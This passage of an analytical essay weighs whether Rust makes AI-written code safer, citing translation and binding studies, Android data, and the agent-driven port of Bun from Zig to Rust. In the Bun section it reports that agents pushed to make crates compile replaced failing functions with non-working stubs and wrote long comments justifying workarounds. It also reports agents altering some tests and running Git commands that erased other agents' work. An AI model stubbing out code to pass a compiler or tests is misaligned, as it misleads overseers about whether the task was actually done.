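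The C cache had a similar problem. Classmethod had new sessions review the finished code, and the reviewer warned of a use-after-free risk in the C, C++ and Zig versions because the result of `cache_get` can become invalid, like the pointer from `list_first`. For Rust, the reviewer noted that the borrow checker prevents this, but complained that the function is awkward to call because it needs exclusive access to the cache. The C version had passed every test despite the risk in its interface. This is only one example, but it is the difference ownership checks are supposed to make.

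The model stored the cache's records in an array and linked them by index, which avoided conflicts with the borrow checker. It wrote no unsafe code, but a stale index could still refer to the wrong record.

Larger benchmarks tend to leave Rust out. Wu and colleagues tested seven languages, but not Rust. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared the security of code from 32 models in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For 27 of the models, C had the highest rate of vulnerable code. Memory errors weren't the reason, since every model had its lowest rate of vulnerable code on a separate group of C tasks about memory safety.

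### What makes the comparison hard

Models have been trained on very different amounts of code in each language. The Zig thread pool failed to build partly because a recent version of Zig had moved the function `sleep`, and that failure reflects the model's training data more than Zig's safety. C has fifty years of public code, but much of it contains memory errors. Published Rust has nearly always passed the borrow checker, so a model that imitates it may write safer code even before the compiler checks it. That benefit would be hard to separate from the benefit of the compiler's checks.

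The choice of task can also favour one language for reasons unrelated to ownership. When writing the cache in C, the model had to build its own hash table out of pointers, while in Rust it used the one in the standard library. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes a similar effect for escaping (neutralizing special characters in untrusted text). Models did this least often in C, where they had to write the function themselves, whereas Python and Go need only a single call. A different problem with short tasks is that they seldom free memory, so the borrow checker has little to catch.

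Programs that never compile distort the comparison further. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), three older models wrote 240 Rust programs that used standard encryption methods, and only 23.3% compiled. Researchers comparing Rust with C could count the rest as safe, count them as unsafe, or leave them out. If they leave them out, they may be comparing easy Rust programs with both easy and hard C programs.

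A made-up example shows the size of this effect. Suppose a model writes 100 C programs, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Memory errors occur in 4 of the easy ones and 12 of the hard ones, so the overall rate is 16%. Now suppose a useless compiler rejects 15 of the hard programs at random. On average, 3 of the remaining 5 hard programs have an error, and the rate among programs that compile is

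(4 + 3) / 85 ≈ 8%.

The compiler seems to have halved the error rate without making any of the code safer. A fair study would let the agent keep working until its code compiled, then compare only the tasks it completed in both languages.

The encryption study also illustrates what a count of memory errors would miss. Of the programs that compiled, 57% had a cryptographic vulnerability, and all three models sometimes reused a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. To the compiler, a nonce is usually just a few bytes. (A library could define a nonce type that the encryption function takes by value, and then Rust's move rule would reject a second use.)

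Researchers would also have to decide how to count crashes. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted a check for an empty list in libheif, and its C++ program read invalid memory. The same omission in Rust would cause a panic. A benchmark of crashes would count both failures, but a benchmark of memory corruption would count only the one in C++.

### Google's Android figures

The strongest evidence from production software comes from Android. In November 2025, Vander Stoep reported that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. Google describes the difference as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

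The one vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Developers fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because the allocator surrounds some blocks of memory with inaccessible pages, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory.

The Rust rate is uncertain because it rests on a single bug. If such bugs occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The upper end is 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Chance is therefore a smaller concern than whether the two bodies of code are comparable. People have had much longer to find vulnerabilities in the C and C++ code, and Google chose which parts of Android to write in Rust.

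The figures on day-to-day development come from a closer comparison. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, all written by Google's Android developers, many of whom use both languages.

| | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Medium and large changes that developers later rolled back | about a quarter as many |
| Revisions before approval | about 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | about 25% less |

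Developers roll back changes for many reasons, so the fourfold difference suggests that Rust prevents more than memory errors. But Google didn't assign languages at random, so some of the difference could come from the kind of project or developer that ends up using Rust.

### From human developers to models

People wrote most of this code, or at least reviewed it closely. The compiler's guarantee for safe code is the same whoever writes it, but the guarantee doesn't cover unsafe code. Let u be the share of lines in unsafe blocks and d the number of memory errors per million lines of unsafe code. If safe code adds none, the number of memory errors per million lines of the whole program is

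u × d.

This is a simplification, because the mistake may be in safe code that an unsafe block relies on. About 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, so the overall rate of 0.2 implies d is only 5. The other rows below are hypothetical.

| Share of unsafe code | Errors per million unsafe lines | Errors per million lines overall | Reduction compared with C's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 (as in Android) | 0.2 | 5,000-fold |
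| 4% | 1,000 (as in C) | 40 | 25-fold |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 5-fold |
| 98% | 1,000 | 980 | almost none |

Vander Stoep suggests that Android's unsafe code has so few errors because reviewers check it especially closely and developers wrap it in safe interfaces. A team that merges an agent's code without reading it would lose the close review and might lose the safe interfaces too. Its code could still have far fewer memory errors than it would in C, but there's no reason to expect a 1,000-fold reduction.

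The review and rollback figures are even less likely to apply to AI-written code. An agent can revise code with little effort, and time in review depends on how quickly people can check a colleague's work. The figure for C might change too, since a model's C may be better or worse than Android's.

It therefore matters how much unsafe code models write and how often they get it wrong. Studies of translation from C help show how much they write, while studies of bindings help show how often it is wrong.

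### Contest programs translated into Rust

Translation is useful for comparing languages because each Rust program has a C original that is supposed to do the same thing. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2025) had six models, all now old, translate 2,653 C programs from programming contests. If the Rust version didn't compile, the model got the compiler's messages and up to five attempts to repair it. If those failed, it got more attempts, with an explanation of the rule it had broken and examples of correct code. The program then had to pass tests, and the model could make further repairs.

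These repairs raised the share of correct translations from 54% to 80% for GPT-4o, the best model, and from 10% to 22% for Llama 3, the weakest. GPT-4o got 522 of its 558 rejected programs to compile, but only 43% of those passed their tests at that stage. The researchers observe that models often fail to preserve a program's intended behavior while repairing it.

Borrowing conflicts made up only about 3% of the errors that remained after the ordinary repairs, counting the eight most frequent kinds. Mismatched types and missing traits made up more than half.

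The prompt told the models not to write unsafe code, and only 0.9% to 4.4% of translations contained any, depending on the model. *AdaTrans* says that models frequently resort to unsafe blocks when the borrow checker rejects their code, which seems to conflict with these rates, but it makes the claim as background and its own measurements don't support it. *AdaTrans* used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to translate C solutions to 104 LeetCode problems.

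| Method | Compiled | Correct | Files with unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust, which follows fixed rules | 96.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, one attempt | 57.0% | 25.2% | 1.05% |
| GPT-4o mini with the *AdaTrans* repair method | 95.5% | 81.1% | 1.19% |

In each run of the full method, exactly one successful translation contained unsafe code. In the recurring case, the unsafe code came from global variables, not a borrowing conflict. The C program kept its lookup tables in global variables, and the model copied that design into Rust, where changing a global variable directly requires an unsafe block.

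The figures cover only finished programs, so they could leave out unsafe code in attempts the model later discarded. In one example that the study follows step by step, the first attempt used unsafe code, but the successful one, 13 repairs later, had none. Contest programs are also short and self-contained, so they rarely need data structures that fit badly with Rust's rules.

C2Rust translated nearly every program correctly, but 98% of the lines it produced were in unsafe blocks, which puts it in the last row of the earlier table. The model wrote almost entirely safe code but mistranslated about a fifth of the programs.

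*AdaTrans* also tests how much a compiler can do alone. In one variant, the model received only compiler errors and stopped as soon as its code compiled. Of the final programs, 96.8% compiled but only 46.8% were correct. When the same model instead made 20 independent attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 61.5% of the problems. In the full method, wrong behaviour, which no compiler reports, accounted for 42% of the unsolved cases at the first repair and 86% by the nineteenth, as the compiler errors disappeared.

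### Do the flaws in the C code survive?

Farrukh and colleagues also checked whether translation removed flaws from the original programs. A bounded model checker found 10,375 potential flaws in the C code, and the researchers ran the Rust versions on inputs that triggered them. One C program calculated an array index from an input number, so entering −192 made it read outside the array. The Rust version panicked instead. They concluded in their 2025 preprint that translation had dealt with every type of flaw.

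The later version, *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026), reports that some types of flaw persist in the Rust translations. The researchers can't always replay a flaw in the Rust program because the checker's traces are sometimes incomplete. They ran three Rust analysis tools, which found nothing, then checked translations by hand for arithmetic overflows and null pointers and found both.

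The overflows remain because release builds wrap integer arithmetic by default. Functions such as `checked_add` detect an overflow in any build, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used them.

The null pointer came from a mistake in a loop. A C program that stores sorted keys in a tree shifts existing entries to the right to make room for a new one. GPT-4o reversed the ends of the range:

```c
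for (i = num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--)       /* C */
```

```rust
for i in (num_keys..insertion_point).rev()         // GPT-4o's version
```

If the tree node holds one key and the new key goes in position 0, the C loop runs once, with i = 1. The Rust range goes from 1 up to 0, so it is empty and nothing moves. The pointer in position 1 remains null, and a later search follows it in an unsafe block and crashes. The correct range is `(insertion_point + 1..=num_keys).rev()`. The logic error became a memory error because the model had kept C's pointers, whereas in safe Rust it would have produced a wrong answer or a panic.

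The findings of the two versions therefore differ less than their conclusions do. Neither version reports an out-of-bounds access or a use-after-free that remained in safe Rust. The overflows that remain can still give wrong results, but they are no longer undefined behaviour. The null pointer needed unsafe code.

The experiment is also a weak test of Rust's ownership checks. About 60% of the flaws in the C programs were buffer overflows or out-of-bounds array accesses, and another 28% were arithmetic overflows. Only 17 of the 10,375 flaws involved using memory after its release or freeing an invalid pointer. Rust catches out-of-bounds accesses at run time, without the borrow checker.

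### Larger programs

Language interpreters are a harder test, because they manage many linked objects and often run untrusted code. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) had agents translate six interpreters, each with 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. Their system, Reboot, first removes features from the C program one by one until almost nothing is left. For the JavaScript interpreter mujs, the smallest version could only print text. Agents translate that version and then restore the features in order, testing a complete program at every stage.

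| | Range over the six interpreters |
|---|---|
| Tests available to the agents | 100% passed |
| Separate tests the agents never saw | 62–92% passed |
| Time | 28–90 hours |
| Cost | $460–$1,780 |
| Human interventions, about five minutes each | 1–11 |

To test security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs before translating it. The memory errors, including heap overflows and use-after-free, were gone from the Rust version. Safe Rust rules out these errors, even though the model may have remembered some of the public fixes, so the result mainly confirms that the agents managed to produce a working interpreter without unsafe code.

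The changes inside mujs show how ownership replaces manual bookkeeping. Its C code for regular expressions keeps extra pointers to everything it has allocated, so that an error handler can free it all after the program jumps out of the middle of a function. The Rust version doesn't need these pointers, because owners release their objects and functions return errors to their callers.

Every translation passed all the tests the agents were given, but between 8% and 38% of the unseen tests failed. Most of the translated programs also ran 1.28 to 1.51 times slower than the originals. Fil-C has roughly the same overhead in good cases, and it usually doesn't require translating the program.

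Translation also provides evidence about how much of a program a model needs to see. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, a presentation on translating C to Rust, describes giving the model the full Rust bodies of functions one call away from the function it is translating, and only the signatures of the other finished functions. Intel found that this didn't reduce the quality of the translation. To work out what a C data structure was for, however, the model needed examples of how the program used it, sometimes from hundreds of functions. This fits Tratt's argument, because the model could rely on Rust signatures but had to reconstruct the equivalent facts about the C code from its callers.

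Models don't always estimate accurately how much unsafe code they have written. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) had several OpenAI models translate Unix tools, then compared the models' estimates of the remaining unsafe code with an actual count. The two agreed closely for `head` and `split`, which ended up with almost none. They differed for other programs, and the researchers suspect that the models had trouble tracking aliases and data between functions in longer code. Teams should therefore measure an agent's unsafe code with a tool.

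### Bindings to C libraries

A binding has to use unsafe code, so it is the best place to see how often agents get such code wrong. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) used agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, to write Rust bindings for libgit2 and for FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video libraries. Each binding covered about 42% of the library's public interface, took two to two and a half days, and cost a little over $2,000. About 17% of the non-test code was in unsafe blocks, four times the share in Android.

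The agents had a lot of help. A specially written library provided Rust types that own C objects and release them through the right C function. The full test suite ran under three sanitizers at the end of every batch of work, and the tests eventually covered 99% of the Rust code. Reviewing agents, often running a different model, then looked for problems the tests had missed. They could report undefined behaviour only if they had written a program that demonstrated it.

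| Undefined behaviour that reviewers found | libgit2 | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from safe Rust | 6 | 4 |
| Reachable only through an unsafe function, used as documented | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **8** | **13** |

The reviewing agents fixed all 21. Seven were out-of-bounds accesses and four were use-after-free errors. In one of the out-of-bounds accesses, safe Rust code could add an object with a SHA-256 identifier to a Git repository that uses shorter SHA-1 identifiers, and libgit2 then wrote past the end of a heap block. Both kinds of identifier had the same Rust type, so the compiler couldn't detect the mismatch.

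Momeu and colleagues then had the same reviewing agents examine git2, the established libgit2 binding that people had developed over several years. The agents read 19 of its 64 source files, at a cost of $44, and found 25 defects that safe code could trigger, compared with six in all for the agent-written binding. But git2 may cover more of libgit2, its tests don't run under sanitizers, and the models had probably learned from its code. The result suggests that agents can write unsafe code about as carefully as experienced people when they follow strict procedures and a second agent reviews the work. Nobody has measured what they would produce without that help.

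These numbers also put Android's 0.2 in perspective. The two new bindings have about 36,000 lines of Rust apart from tests, so 21 defects amount to

21 / 0.036 ≈ 580 per million lines.

This is close to Android's historical figure for C and C++, but the two aren't equivalent. The reviewers looked for any possible misuse before release, while Google counts vulnerabilities. Also, six of the defects were arithmetic overflows in FFmpeg's own C code. Even so, the rate of memory errors in Rust clearly depends on how much of the code is unsafe and how hard someone looks for errors.

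The 213 bugs that Momeu and Sen found in 19 existing packages show where such code goes wrong:

| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A length, index, pointer or other value crosses between Rust and C unchecked | 65 |
| A reference outlives the memory it refers to | 56 |
| Threads share an object that isn't safe to share | 24 |
| Code breaks Rust's aliasing rules | 16 |
| C calls back into Rust at a time the binding didn't allow for | 11 |
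| A number changes when converted between types | 11 |
| Other causes | 30 |

A program could trigger 191 of the 213 bugs without containing any unsafe code. One of the threading bugs was in git2. libgit2's rules don't allow two threads to use a repository at once, and git2 correctly prevents threads from sharing one. But a `Diff`, which represents the changes between two versions, contains a hidden pointer to its repository, and git2 had a handwritten declaration that `Diff` is `Send`. This let a program move a `Diff` to another thread and use the same repository from both. ThreadSanitizer reported a data race in all ten test runs. The maintainers fixed the bug by removing the declaration.

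Most of the 213 bugs occur only when a program uses a package in an unusual way. To see how many matter in practice, Momeu and Sen also examined three programs built on these packages. One was Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, which uses git2 and a binding to curl. Those two packages had 44 of the bugs, but Cargo reached only two. One of the two breaks Rust's aliasing rules but doesn't corrupt memory with current compilers. A more worrying bug in git2 affected gitui, a program for working with Git repositories. A repository with a maliciously crafted index file could make gitui read past the end of a block of memory when the user selected lines to commit.

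## A large test case: Bun's port from Zig to Rust by Claude

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Most of it was in Zig until May 2026, when agents running Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. By comparison, the largest interpreter in the study by Wang and colleagues had about 23,000 lines.

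The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026). He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run its coding agent, Claude Code. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Anthropic sells that model, so he has a reason to present the result favourably. But he describes several failures in detail, and other people have examined the public code.

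### Bun's memory errors

Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Its `defer` keyword runs cleanup code at the end of a block, but the programmer has to remember to write it wherever it is needed. Bun's developers also had to keep track of both manually managed memory and JavaScript's objects, which a garbage collector frees automatically. Their code also calls functions that users wrote in JavaScript, and these can change the data Bun is working on.

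In one of the bugs Sumner lists, Bun's HTTP/2 code held pointers to entries in a hash table while it ran a user's callback. The callback started another request, the table moved its entries to make room, and the pointers became invalid. This is the same kind of bug as the growable-list example, but here the code that triggers the move is in a user's program, which Bun's developers have never seen.

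Bun's rewrite plan, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, classifies 108 of the project's last 150 changes as related to memory safety. It says 75 of those concerned bugs that would not compile in a language with automatic cleanup, moves and a borrow checker. That isn't quite right for the largest group, about a third of all the changes, which dealt with code that failed to free something after an error. Rust's compiler accepts leaks, though automatic cleanup prevents most of them. Another 14 or so of the 108 were in C++, and according to the plan, bugs like those can be expected in any language.

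According to Sumner, Bun's developers were already running the tests with AddressSanitizer on every change, shipping bounds-checked builds on Windows and fuzzing Bun around the clock. Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), disputes the claim about fuzzing. He writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Bun's team had told his team that they weren't fuzzing anything.

### From a porting guide to passing tests

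Sumner wanted Rust code that looked as if a program had converted it from Zig, with the same structure and behaviour. He could then use the existing tests, and his team would recognize the code. He ported everything at once because an incremental port needs temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust code.

He began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide.

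The next step was to work out lifetimes, because Rust needs to know how long a pointer stored in a structure remains valid and Zig code doesn't record this. Agents read every field of every structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime for the difficult ones. Two other agents then checked each proposal for mistakes. The resulting table had 2,253 rows, according to *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis by an outside developer who used AI research agents. Agents translating a file were prompted to look up its rows in the table. Gopinathan had argued that a translator must work out such facts from the whole program. The agents did this once, in advance, so that they could translate each file with much less context.

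After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each Rust file, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. About 64 agents worked at a time. At first, some ran Git commands that set aside or erased the work of other agents sharing the same copy of the repository, so Sumner banned those commands. At its peak, the system produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

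The Zig program had been a single compilation unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, Rust's units of compilation. Once agents had removed the circular dependencies between crates, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The system saved each crate's errors to a file and divided them among the agents. This is the compiler loop that Rust's advocates describe, on a very large scale. Sumner doesn't say how many of the errors concerned ownership, and most of the eleven he shows are about functions that agents had not yet ported or connected, so the total is not a count of memory bugs.

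As critics of the loop would expect, the agents also began to take shortcuts when Sumner asked them to get all the crates to compile. They replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right signature and compile but don't do the work, and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

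Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they didn't need translating. The Rust version panicked as soon as it first started. Agents then worked through the commands and the test files, and in two days the number of failing files on the project's test servers fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after every test had passed on every platform. The Linux run included 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks.

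Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. michaellady points out that no person formally approved the change, although Sumner says he read much of the code next to the Zig original.

### What caught which bug

| Bug | What caught it |
|---|---|
| Use-after-free and double free in safe code | The compiler |
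| Memory freed while a C library still held a pointer to it | A reviewing agent |
| Compiled code that ignored a change made by a callback | Agents inspecting machine code |
| A safe function that returned a pointer to freed memory | An outside developer, using a test tool |
| A write one place past the end of an array | A run-time bounds check |
| An assertion that did necessary work | Neither types nor tests |

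The first row describes what Rust guarantees. Nobody has published a count of how often the compiler actually stopped such errors during the port.

**The double free** was in code that closes the pipes to another program. Simplified, it read:

```rust
Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);    // libuv finishes this later
}                                 // Rust frees pipe here
```

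When the C library libuv closes a pipe, it keeps the pointer until the next turn of its event loop, then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the memory. But `pipe` owned that memory, so Rust would already have freed it at the closing brace. libuv would have used freed memory, and the callback would then have freed it again. A reviewing agent, instructed to assume the changed lines were wrong, found the bug from those lines alone. The fix stops Rust from freeing the pipe and leaves that to libuv.

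Rust's automatic cleanup contributed to this bug, since Zig would not have freed the pipe at the closing brace. The signature of `close` also contributed, because it only borrowed the pipe although libuv still needed it. If `close` had taken ownership, Rust would not have freed the pipe there.

**The ignored change** came from a Rust rule that normally prevents bugs. While a method holds an exclusive reference to an object, the compiler assumes that nothing else changes the object, so it can skip rereading values. The port gave such references to methods that run JavaScript callbacks, and a callback could reach the same object through another pointer. Suppose a method checks that a connection is open, runs a callback that closes it, and then checks again. The second check finds the connection closed in Zig, but in the Rust version the compiler could reuse the first result, and the method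 would continue with a closed connection.

The borrow checker didn't report an error because the other pointer was raw. According to michaellady, agents found 277 suspicious places, kept 73 after review and confirmed from the machine code that 23 were compiled wrongly. Another 46 were undefined behaviour that the compiler had not yet exploited. The team then changed the program that generates the bindings between JavaScript and Rust so that they pass shared references by default instead of exclusive ones. Two days after the merge, michaellady found that one of the 23 still lacked its fix. An earlier version of the analysis wrongly reported that the team had never changed the default.

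The dangling pointer was in `PathString`, a type that stores the address and length of a file path. As Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains, safe code could make a `PathString` from some bytes, free the bytes and then request the path, which would return a reference to the freed memory. The compiler could not detect the error because an unsafe block inside `PathString` had removed the link between the lifetimes of the `PathString` and the bytes. A developer reported the bug within a day of the merge, demonstrating it with a short program rather than a crash in Bun itself.

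The demonstration used Miri, which interprets a Rust program and reports undefined behaviour that occurs during the run. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one proposed fix, which marked the function that creates a `PathString` as unsafe, making callers responsible for keeping the bytes alive. Bun's automated tests now run Miri on a growing part of the code. According to its documentation, Miri, like a sanitizer, can detect problems only in the executions it checks.

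**The out-of-bounds write** was in a list of file names. Bun first fills a main list and then up to 4,095 overflow blocks. The Zig code made each block large enough for 2,048 names, but the port contained a placeholder of 64, with a comment saying that a later stage would supply the real value. No later stage did. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names, which gives these limits:

Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 ≈ 8.4 million
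Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Real projects exceeded the port's limit of 270,272 names. The program then tried to use block 4,095, one past the last, because the agents had copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and Rust panicked. The Zig version for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks and would have written past the end of the array, but only after 8.4 million names. The port therefore made an old bug much easier to reach, though Rust's bounds check limited the damage. Sumner acknowledges that Zig would also have panicked if his team had used its safer build mode on those systems.

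**The assertion** is the plainest case of a bug that Rust's rules don't address:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

The call adds a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call happens in every build. Rust leaves out the `debug_assert!` line in release builds, including the call inside it, so page refreshing broke in those builds for some projects but worked in debug builds. Comparing the two versions line by line doesn't help much because they look almost the same, and type checking doesn't catch the bug because the types are correct.

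Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looked the same but behaved differently. In one case, Bun's interactive update command listed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, because Rust processed colour codes after inserting the package name rather than before.

### How much of the improvement came from Rust?

In July, Bun reported that the preview of version 1.4.0 fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in 1.3.14, the last Zig version. The port had introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed. The 128 bugs range from crashes and leaks to help text in the wrong colours, so not all of them are memory errors.

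The most striking result is for a program that bundles the same 60-module project over and over:

| Memory in use after | 500 builds | 1,000 builds | 1,500 builds | 2,000 builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zig version | 1,914 MB | 3,506 MB | 5,097 MB | 6,745 MB |
| Rust version | 526 MB | 586 MB | 608 MB | 609 MB |

Between 500 and 2,000 builds, the Zig version lost

(6,745 − 1,914) / 1,500 ≈ 3.2 MB per build,

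while the Rust version levelled off. But translation alone didn't do this. The team had also extended LeakSanitizer, a tool that reports unreleased memory, to cover all the memory that Bun's native code allocates. Rust helped with the repair. An earlier attempt in Zig never got merged, partly because without automatic cleanup the developers found it hard to be confident in the change.

Other improvements have similarly mixed causes:

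| Improvement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Leaked file paths after errors | Rust's automatic cleanup |
| About 15 proposed parser fixes | New fuzzing, with 100 billion runs |
| 36 reachable security problems | A security audit after the merge |
| 2 to 5% more speed | Optimizing C++ and Rust code together |
| About 20% smaller program on Linux and Windows | Less compile-time code generation, plus changes to linking and language data |

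Kelley argues that the last two have little to do with Rust. He writes that Zig has long supported the same kind of optimization, and that his team had warned Bun for years about overusing compile-time code generation.

The team dropped three security fixes that a tool had applied automatically, michaellady notes, because one introduced a use-after-free, another kept a reference for too long and the third didn't fix the vulnerability.

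Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, provides outside evidence that the Rust version was better, but not that ownership was the reason. After Prisma paused and resumed a virtual machine, the old Bun still counted dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. A Prisma engineer reported that the Rust version handled this perfectly. The borrow checker is an unlikely explanation because a count of live connections can be wrong in any language.

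Kelley objects more broadly that developers mainly get rid of bugs by spending time on them, as the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, did. He has an interest in the dispute, since Bun was one of the best-known programs in his language, but Sumner partly agrees with him. Sumner writes that other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs and that few programs mix garbage collection with manual memory management. Nobody gave the Zig code the same reviews, leak detection, fuzzing and $165,000 of model use, so the effect of Rust can't be separated from the effect of that work.

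### The dispute over unsafe code

The agents used `unsafe` about 13,000 times, covering 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Sumner rounds this to 4%, about the same share as in Android's Rust. Most of the blocks (78%) contain only one line, such as a call into a C library.

nlsmdn, in *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars*, gives the critics' view. The port is a line-by-line translation that keeps Zig's habits, and some of those habits are unsound in Rust. It had about 13 unsafe blocks per thousand lines in mid-May, compared with about 7 in Deno, another JavaScript runtime written in Rust. More than half of Bun's files contained some. One commenter whom nlsmdn quotes called the result "Zig disguised as Rust". Others thought that the team should have replaced one component at a time, as the developers of the Fish shell did when they moved from C++ to Rust.

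Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report, replies that the comparison with Deno is uneven. Deno keeps its connection to a C++ JavaScript engine in a separate project and writes much of its runtime in TypeScript, while Bun's count includes everything. This is a fair objection to the ratio, but the audit also found that about 9,300 of Bun's 13,365 unsafe blocks could be replaced with safe code, which supports the complaint that the port used far more unsafe code than it needed. The audit also listed safe functions that could cause undefined behaviour and gave priority to correcting them. By July, Bun still had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`. Sumner had always planned to make the code more idiomatic after the release.

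The number of blocks matters less than how many of them are wrong. At Android's rate of 5 memory errors per million unsafe lines, Bun's 27,000 lines would contain

0.027 × 5 ≈ 0.1 errors.

At the historical rate for Android's C and C++, they would contain 27. The 23 miscompiled places and `PathString` make 24. This comparison is as rough as the one for the libgit2 and FFmpeg bindings, and the team fixed nearly all of the 23 before the merge. But a quick translation doesn't seem to achieve Android's very low rate.

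The critics also distrust the tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, but agents changed some. One reviewer complained about a test that now passed only because it paused first. Another change is easier to defend. The original test gave Bun 25,000 nested tables and checked that it reported running out of stack space. The Rust version uses less stack, so it read the tables successfully and the old test failed.

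Kelley asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines that nobody had fully reviewed. Passing the suite is much stronger evidence that the two versions behave alike than that either is free of memory errors, but the suite still missed the 19 regressions. The team might have caught more regressions by running both versions on random inputs and comparing the results, as michaellady recommends. Just before the merge, the team deleted its lists of known differences and miscompilations, which made it harder for outsiders to check which ones remained.

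AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the guide, the lifetime table and the trial run. Those steps distinguish it from asking a model for a program and accepting whatever compiles. But the reviewers were mostly other copies of Claude, and they missed the 64-name placeholder even though the comment above it called it a stand-in.

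### After July 2026

Many people were running the Rust version before its stable release. Claude Code had used it since June 17, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* that his copy of Claude Code contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

The stable release, which Sumner had announced for July 7, took longer. On July 27, Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. Over the previous 18 days, the number of open change proposals from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted more than 5,000 open proposals of all kinds by mid-August. The backlog suggests that agents were producing changes faster than the project could handle them, although a proposal isn't a defect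 and many of these may have been minor.

Bun (2026) reports that version 1.4, released on August 20, fixes more than 2,900 issues and reduces the peak memory of web servers by 13 to 48%. Neither figure is due to Rust alone. The issue count goes back to version 1.3.0, which was still in Zig, and the team had also moved the JavaScript engine to a different memory allocator.

Two weeks later, version 1.4.1 fixed another 202 issues. The release notes label at least seven as regressions from 1.4.0 (Bun, 2026). For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. The notes don't list which bugs came from the port, and 1.4.0 also contained many new features. Some fixes were for crashes and leaks. In one case, Bun crashed if a JavaScript buffer shrank while Bun was compressing it. The buffer belongs to the JavaScript engine, which is written in C++, so Rust's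 compiler can't track changes in its size. Sumner's list of old Zig bugs included a similar one, in which a callback resized a buffer that Bun was copying.

Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe a panic in `bun install`, where a bounds check stopped the program from reading past the end of a range. They also describe a leak, introduced in 1.4.1, in which a timer could keep data in memory for an hour after the program had finished with it.

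Another bug fixed in 1.4.2 resembles a double free. Linux identifies each open file by a number, called a file descriptor. If a particular system call failed, Bun closed the same descriptor twice. If another part of the program had opened a file in between and received the same number, Bun would close that file instead. Rust can prevent this when a value owns the descriptor and closes it once, but not when code passes around the bare number, which can go stale like the index that led to the wrong patient.
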